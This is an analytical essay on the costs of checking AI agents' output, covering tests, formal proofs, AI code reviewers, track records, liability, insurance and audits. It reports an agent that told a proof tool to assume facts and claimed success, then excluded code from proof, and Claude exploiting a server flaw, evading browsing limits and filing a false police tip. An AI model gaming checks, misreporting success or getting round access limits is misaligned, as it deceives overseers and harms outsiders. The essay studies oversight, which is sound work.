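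Tests are more useful for rejecting work than for approving it. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 60 pass the tests, and half of those are good enough to merge. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing all 100 takes 50 hours, or 100 minutes per usable change. Reviewing only the 60 that pass takes 30 hours, or an hour per usable change. This loses few good changes. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI points out that tests can still be too strict when they check for one particular solution.

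Agents can also write tests, but an agent that has misunderstood a tax rule may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof can cover every case, not just the ones a test checks. Lean is a programming language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the conclusion follows.

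Mathematicians have recently used Lean on a huge scale. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages, and a reviewer needed two months of intensive checking to find a gap in an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days in 2026 to write a version that Lean could check. It has 13 million lines, and at 300 lines an hour one person would need more than 20 working years to read them.

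Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. In October 2026, after 24 days' work by dozens of agents under human direction, Axiom released a Lean version with 43.1 million lines. Translating the proof exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

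In the single-task formula, a proof checker cuts *v*, the cost of checking, but raises *a*, the cost of using the agent. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the Fermat project's output would have cost about $300,000 at a similar model's list price. That is far too much to spend on a routine billing fix, but most software needs much shorter proofs.

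Mathematicians are starting to wait for these checks before they announce results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster made three results public in September but held back a fourth because its Lean check hadn't finished.

### Checking the statement

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A program also confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics.

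Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, checked the code for tricks. He compiled it, ran the standard checking tool, and had an agent pick out every line that wasn't a definition or a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it found and concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

The statement of the classification is more complicated. It lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, all of which must be defined correctly in Lean. An error in a definition could result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

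Agents can also draft statements and definitions, but Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that these are more likely than human-written ones to differ from the intended meaning. The risk is greater outside mathematics. In an online discussion (Rute and Josephson, 2025), Josephson expected formalising science to require many definitions that no existing library contains.

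The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company's staff found in Lean. A function for cutting up text gave different results in Lean's logic and in the compiled program. This let them prove that an empty piece of text equalled a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel wasn't at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiled program. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't exploit this bug. Lean's developers closed the issue within five days.

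Even a correct proof may be unwelcome in a shared library. Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of it is poor. The library already has about 3,000 open pull requests. Its maintainers also need code that others can understand and build on, and a proof checker can't judge whether code meets that standard.

### Verified software

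The same method works for software if someone can write down what a program must do. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gives a simple example for a bank: an account opened under any unused customer number must start with a balance of zero. A test could try a thousand customer numbers, but a proof covers every possible number and every possible state of the bank's records.

But on its own, this specification would allow a program that erased everyone else's account whenever a new customer joined. Someone has to notice that the specification lacks a rule about the other accounts.

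Ye and colleagues asked agents to write both code and proofs for 43 projects based on real software. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved everything required for 27 of them within 90 minutes, while the next best model did so for eight. GPT-5.5 met 87% of the individual specifications, but the ones it failed tended to be about how a whole program behaves. The grader rejected some of its proofs as cheating. Ye and colleagues also found errors in their own specifications and reference code that human reviewers had missed, because agents could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet.

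Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents to write the code, tests and proofs for security software in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. He compares this with a 2025 system that only added proof annotations to existing code and fully succeeded on 50.7% of its benchmark. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer working by hand. This reduced human time by a factor of about 40, or 20 after counting extra review and preparation, though the estimate rests on a single comparison.

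Most of the software was proved free only of certain failures, such as reading outside a block of memory. It wasn't proved to do its job correctly, so some serious mistakes got through. In a program for secure remote connections, the agent swapped two fields in the recipe for creating encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order of the fields. The connection seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

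The agent also looked for ways around the checks. When it couldn't prove some facts, it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent then began excluding parts of the code from proof, which is harder to ban because it has legitimate uses.

A specification can still be much quicker to check than the code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which engineers read a 25-line specification instead of the program. If the program has 2,500 lines and each line of the specification takes ten times as long to check, review time still falls by 90%. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which reports on agents that built verified software without human code review, also concludes that people should now concentrate on specifications.

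This approach requires a precise description of good work. A specification can state that an invoice's total must equal its items plus tax, but a person has to decide which tax rule applies. Philipp points out that no proof can establish whether an interface feels smooth. Little of what matters in a plan to enter a new market could be stated formally.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can check work that has no formal specification, but they miss many bugs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that review agents caught about 40% of the issues in its test set. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave reviewers 174 changes, each with one known defect. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects.

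Newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. A reviewer running Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time, while one running Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, did so 71.9% of the time. Performance dropped by up to a quarter on one large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

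Yang and colleagues measured how many bugs the reviewers found but not how many false alarms they raised. A reviewer that made five comments on every change could score well even if most were wrong. Pereira and colleagues measured the share of comments that other AI models judged useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well, with 78% of its comments judged useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects. These judgments are rough. One AI judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 72% of comments, and the experts often disagreed with one another.

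An AI reviewer saves human time only if people read less. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but not more serious ones, and didn't save them any time. At the company He and colleagues studied, people did read less closely, which saves time but makes it more important to know what the tools miss.

### When checkers miss the same bugs

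A second checker catches fewer of the remaining errors if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. If each checker misses a share *q* of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2², or 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%.

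| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still catches two in five of the errors that the first one missed, which is well worth a few cents of computing. But a firm may wrongly assume that the checkers are independent and expect only a third of the errors that actually escape both.

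AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. It also warns of affinity bias, an AI judge's tendency to favour models that resemble it. An agent's work should therefore go to a reviewer from a different developer where possible.

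Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how correlated two code reviewers' missed bugs are.

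Comparing models' answers can't reveal an error they share, because the answers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) avoids this problem in its experiments by pairing each claim with its logical opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The paper then looks for signs of shared errors in the models' internal activity.

People and AI reviewers may make a better pair. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterward. If human reviewers catch 80% of bugs and the AI catches 64.2% of the rest, about 7% get past both, and the correlation between human and AI misses is about 0.15. These estimates are rough because the bugs in the benchmark aren't a random sample, and the models may have seen some of the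 fixes during training. They also assume that people review as carefully with an AI reviewer as they did without one.

Different kinds of checks can also catch errors that the others miss. The swapped fields in Philipp's program passed every proof, but OpenSSH exposed them immediately because its developers had written it independently.

### Approving a process instead of each output

People can also check an agent's work until its record is good enough, then let it continue with only occasional checks. Statisticians have a simple rule for how long a spotless record must be. If an agent fails with probability *f*, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a failure is

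(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*fn*)

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3, where *f* is the failure rate. So, by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in *N* takes about 3*N* trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Checking time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours |
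| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.5 million hours |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7*N*.

A medical pilot in Utah relaxes its checks in this way. Since October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) explains that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

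By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would show that it is probably below 0.6%. If the physicians noticed only half of the errors, the 0.6% limit would double to 1.2%. An error rate of 1.2% could be acceptable for acne, especially because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but it would be far too high for chemotherapy doses.

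The saving depends on how many patients use the service. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week after the first 500, they would review about 1,500 in the first year. That is 8% of the prescriptions for a service with 20,000 patients, but most of them for one with 2,000.

Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer record, and nobody approves each turn they make. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. However, crashes are easier to notice than most mistakes in office work.

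### Failures that a good record can hide

Even 270 million miles of driving is too little to establish how often the rarest crashes happen. Showing that fatal crashes occur less than once per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A firm that delegates a few thousand tasks a year cannot measure failure rates that low.

Severe failures can also cause large losses during the trial. The agent in the earlier example gained one unit with each success and lost 2,000 with each failure, so it is worth using only if it fails less than once in about 2,000 tasks. Showing that takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000, 6,000 trials would produce about six failures and lose 12,000 units while gaining only about 6,000. The firm would learn that the agent was bad only by suffering the losses it wanted to avoid. It could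 prevent them by checking every output during the trial, but then the agent would save little time until the trial was over.

A good average can also hide poor performance in unusual conditions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Such closures account for few of the miles driven, so cars could handle them badly without much effect on the overall record. Several cars also made the same mistake, whereas the rule of three assumes independent trials. A thousand tasks done under similar conditions may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

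A track record also goes out of date when the agent or its work changes. Suppose a firm delegates 100 tasks a week and wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. It needs 30 weeks without a failure, and by then it may have switched to a newer model. A firm that comes to trust an agent will probably also give it harder tasks, and the agent's success on small billing fixes is weak evidence that it can redesign the billing system.

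Occasional sampling can be slow to reveal such a change. If an agent's error rate suddenly rises to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including an error in the first week. If the rate rises only to 1%, the first error takes more than five weeks on average to appear in a sample, and one error may not make anyone suspect a change.

Firms can speed this up by keeping past tasks with known answers and running each new version of the agent on them. This takes computing time but little human time, though it can't show how the agent will handle new kinds of tasks.

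## Who bears the cost of errors, and what firms have reason to deploy

A firm that knows exactly how reliable its agent is may still check too little, because others bear some of the damage from its errors. In the earlier two-hour task, where the agent is right 80% of the time and an escaped error does 500 minutes' worth of damage, the average loss is 54 minutes if every output is checked and 100 if the check is skipped. But if the firm bears only a quarter of the damage, its own average loss from skipping falls to 25 minutes, which gives it a good reason to skip.

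| The firm's choice | Cost to the firm (minutes per task) | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people on the task | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Check every output | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Check one output in five | 31 | 60 | 91 |
| Check nothing | 25 | 75 | 100 |

If the firm bears a quarter of the damage from errors, skipping the check saves it 29 minutes a task, while other people lose 75. Checking would save the firm time only if it bore more than 54% of the damage. At a quarter, the firm loses 125 minutes to an undetected error, barely more than the 120 it would spend on a repair, so it has almost no reason to look for errors. It would rather use the agent unchecked than do the work by hand even if only 5% of the outputs were good.

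A firm that bears only a quarter of the loss from an error will still check the agent's work if the loss is large enough. If an undetected error does 5,000 minutes of damage, the firm loses an average of 250 minutes a task by skipping the check. If the check also takes 100 minutes instead of 30, delegating with a check takes 124 minutes a task, and the firm will keep people on the task. A firm with both quick and slow checks would give agents only the tasks that are quick to check.

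Firms can also limit how much their agents produce. The ten developers in the earlier example could review 120 pull requests a week while their agents submitted 300. If one change in five contains an error, and each escaped error does 1,000 minutes of damage, an unread change does 200 minutes of damage on average, more than the 120 minutes of work it saves. A firm that bears all the damage should therefore limit its agents to 120 pull requests a week. A firm that bears a quarter of it loses 50 minutes per unread change, so it gains by merging the other 180 without review. The "Hollow Economy" that Catalini and colleagues fear would come from many firms making that choice.

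### Errors that fall on strangers

An agent's errors can affect people who have no dealings with the firm that deploys it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

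In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site suggesting it might know something about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

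Anthropic stood to learn something from the test, while any investigation of the tip would have taken the time of police who had never agreed to check Claude's work. It is also hard to recover damages in court for such small harms. If an agent sent bogus forms to 10,000 organisations and each spent 15 minutes on one, they would waste 2,500 hours in total, but none would lose enough time to make suing worthwhile.

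Anthropic did take on some of the burden afterwards. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic had found the problem itself and chosen to publish it. The police had never noticed the tip, so they could not have put pressure on the company over it.

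### How often people let agents act unapproved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned them off in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

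Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though an interruption doesn't show that someone caught an error. In 32% of cases people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

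The same study looked at the actions of agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds, so the work that is hardest to get right may receive the least attention per step. But only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and skipping a check does little harm when someone can undo the mistake. Claude made these classifications without access to any later review.

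Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who kept approval requests on approved 97% of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is reasonable. People also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they look closely when there is a real decision to make.

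Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to find out whether people read an agent's requests, and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with that automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and someone who could lose a month of work would probably read the requests more carefully. A contractor working on a client's system might behave more like the testers, because most of the damage would fall on the client.

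### How much agent-written code nobody reviews

A user who lets an agent run commands without approval may still read the finished work. Estimates of how often nobody reads it vary widely.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests in its full sample. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for people. Many projects evidently merge a lot of code without review, whoever wrote it, so the 61% figure doesn't by itself show negligence towards AI.

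Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests that public projects merged in May and June 2026, excluding the least popular personal projects. No person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 67% for Claude Code, though 230 pull requests across six agents are too few to rank the agents reliably. The count also leaves out checks by developers who carefully read their agent's work before submitting it under their own name.

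*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work only if that developer counts as an independent reviewer; otherwise it gets less.

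Data from inside companies point the other way. Osmani cites a Faros AI study of 22,000 developers, which found that the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than others. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and the figure gives the increase without the starting level. Osmani thinks reviewers fell behind, code was merged unread, and this became normal without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

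Whether an undetected error matters depends on who it harms. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a developer who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading them. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and has built an automated gate that checks the code. If a project has no users, an error that gets through harms only its author, who can judge whether reading the code is worth the time. Once the project has users, the author may continue to leave code unread for months, even though mistakes now harm other people.

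### What companies measure

LeadDev ran the survey that Kerner describes, and the review vendor CodeRabbit sponsored it. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations have agents review their own code, and 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. An organisation can do both if the agent reviews the code first and a person checks it afterwards.

The human review is often shallow. In the survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 14% worked at organisations with clear review standards that everyone applied consistently.

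A firm can't respond to the cost of errors it doesn't count. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, while 30% said they track how much text their AI tools process, which determines the bill for those tools. At a firm that tracks only that bill, skipping checks will look like a pure saving even if the firm pays for every mistake.

The survey also asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About half (48%) named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes at his company go out without human review, but the company counts the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must send their changes to a human reviewer until their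 record improves, which slows them down.

Some incentives inside firms work in the opposite direction. An employee who is blamed for errors but not rewarded for saving time has a reason to check far more than the firm would want.

### Projects that limit AI submissions

Open-source maintainers can't charge strangers for bad submissions, so some restrict who may submit. The Pi project, for example, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, argues for limiting submissions because they will exceed reviewers' capacity however large it is. OpenClaw, another open-source project, had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026.

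Software projects more often set conditions on AI-assisted contributions than ban them outright. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The 239 practitioners surveyed for the paper wanted AI-written changes to be limited in scope and to come with evidence that someone had understood and tested them.

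These conditions return some of the checking to the contributor, who can do it in less time. If an honest contributor spends 20 minutes running and explaining a change, and this saves the reviewer an hour, the two save 40 minutes overall. The conditions also discourage people who are unwilling to spend the 20 minutes. But an agent can also write a convincing explanation, so reviewers may still need to ask the contributor questions.

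Limits based on trust are harder on newcomers. One study that the paper cites found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. Turning them away loses little code today, but some of them could become future maintainers. Another study estimated that AI-generated submissions had lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors by about 18%. Some of those contributors presumably wrote their changes by hand and are being penalized for other people's carelessness.

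### Can reputation do the job?

Firms may not need outside pressure to verify output if customers punish them for errors. Despite their warnings, Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become a company's most defensible advantage. When anyone can produce cheap output, buyers should pay more for output they can rely on, and each success improves the records a supplier can use to catch later mistakes.

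In the two-hour task, a firm will check the output if it expects to lose more than 270 minutes from an escaped error. A firm that is liable for a quarter of the damage already expects to lose 125 minutes, so it must expect to lose another 145 through harm to its reputation. If customers notice every error, two and a half hours of lost business per error is enough. If they notice one in five, the firm must lose 725 minutes of business, or about 12 hours, for each error they notice.

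Reputation should therefore work well for the billing fix, since customers read their bills and complain, but badly for a security hole that nobody finds for three years, by which time the firm may have changed its agent, staff and name. It also protects a firm's customers better than it protects other people. The police can't take their business away from a company whose agent sends them false tips, because they aren't its customers, although bad publicity may drive some customers away.

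Where buyers can't see quality, competition puts careful firms at a disadvantage, because a careless firm that spends 25 minutes on each task can undercut a careful one that spends 54.

### Making firms pay

If the firm had to pay for all the damage, its cheapest choice would also be the cheapest for society. Courts can sometimes require this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, because its website chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

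Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, and few people would bring a case over that amount. If only one in 20 injured customers files a claim, a firm that fully compensates every claimant still pays for only 5% of the damage. A court could multiply each award by 20 to make up for the missing claims, but it would need to know how many were missing. If it overestimated that number, awards would be too large and firms would check too much.

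The company that developed an agent and the firm that used it may both be responsible for its errors. If they split the damage evenly in the two-hour task, the user bears 250 minutes of loss for each escaped error, just under the 270 that would make checking worthwhile. A negligence rule makes checking worthwhile by holding the user liable for the full 500 minutes if it skipped a reasonable check. The court then has to decide what a reasonable check is, which is difficult when so few firms have consistent standards of their own.

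European law has moved towards stricter liability for developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require injured people to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers mainly injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A small business that lost money because of a faulty billing system would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

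Liability also fails when the firm can't pay, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A start-up with $2 million might deploy an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million in damage. A check that would prevent this costs $20,000 a year. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so the check is well worth paying for from society's point of view. But the start-up can lose only its $2 million, an expected loss of $2,000 a year, so skipping the check would save it a net $18,000 a year.

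### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could solve the start-up's problem. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would charge at least $100,000 a year without the check and much less with it. The start-up would then buy the check to save on the premium. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up runs the check. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the start-up will skip the check and let the insurer pay for any losses.

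In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. One reason some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all is that many firms use the same few models, so a single fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $15 million. But if one faulty update makes every customer's agent fail at once, it owes $1 billion.

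Insurance exclusions might still encourage caution, since a firm without cover has to pay for its own errors. But if the firm has few assets, exclusions just leave victims uncompensated.

Other insurers have chosen to cover AI errors. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began and later fell to 85%, the insurer might pay for the resulting claims. The firm would still bear the losses from the original 5% of errors. Such a policy requires someone to measure the tool's performance at the start, so it creates demand for verification. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to go further and sell agents' work with a guarantee, so that buyers pay for a result and the seller takes the risk.

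### Required human oversight

Lawmakers can also require a person to watch over the AI. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and overseers should guard against automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring decisions and credit scoring, but an agent that repairs billing software would usually fall outside the rules. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

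The main objection is that oversight can turn into a formality. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of those. Requiring human approval as well would have reduced the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%, while interrupting people dozens of times per session. A person who approves everything may also become a convenient target for blame, which would give the firm even less reason to improve its system.

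A better rule might require firms to show that their overseers catch errors. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice. A firm could plant a known error in one of every hundred outputs and report how many its reviewers found. At 100 outputs a week, the firm would collect about 50 results in a year, enough to tell a reviewer who catches 14% of errors from one who catches 80%. Reviewers would also have a reason to stay alert, because they would know that some outputs contained errors.

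### Outside audits

Auditors can check a developer's safety controls once for everyone who uses its agents. If 10,000 firms each checked 500 outputs, at half an hour per output, the work would take 2.5 million hours. One shared trial of the same size would take 250 hours. This is why Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the tools and data for verification as public goods. A shared trial provides less information about any one firm's work, though, so each firm would still need to test the agent on its own kinds of task.

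Six of the largest AI developers agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

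If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, as firms usually do for financial accounts, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors also examine a company's procedures and a sample of its records. They might usefully establish whether a developer would notice a false police tip within days instead of months, but they won't check each piece of code an agent writes for a customer. The accord also doesn't bind the thousands of firms that use agents and decide how much of the agents' work to read.

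### The cost of checking too much

All these remedies can also go too far. If the agent in the two-hour task is right 99% of the time, checking takes 31 minutes on average, while skipping the check loses five. A law requiring the check would make people spend 50 hours checking for each bad output they found, to prevent a loss of a little over eight hours.

Anthropic argues that people already hold agents back more than necessary. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests users were slowly learning to trust abilities the models already had. Users at business customers that adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests than others. These users may have been keener on agents to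 begin with, and Anthropic earns more when agents run for longer, so neither finding proves people were checking too much.

Too much checking can also deprive outsiders of benefits. If Waymo's analysis of its injury crashes is right, requiring a human driver in every car would lead to more injuries among pedestrians and other drivers who had no say in the rule. A firm that ignores harm to outsiders will check too little, and a regulator who hears only about accidents may require too much checking. To set a sensible requirement, the regulator would need to know how often unchecked agents fail and how much damage they do, but most of the firms in LeadDev's survey don't collect those figures.
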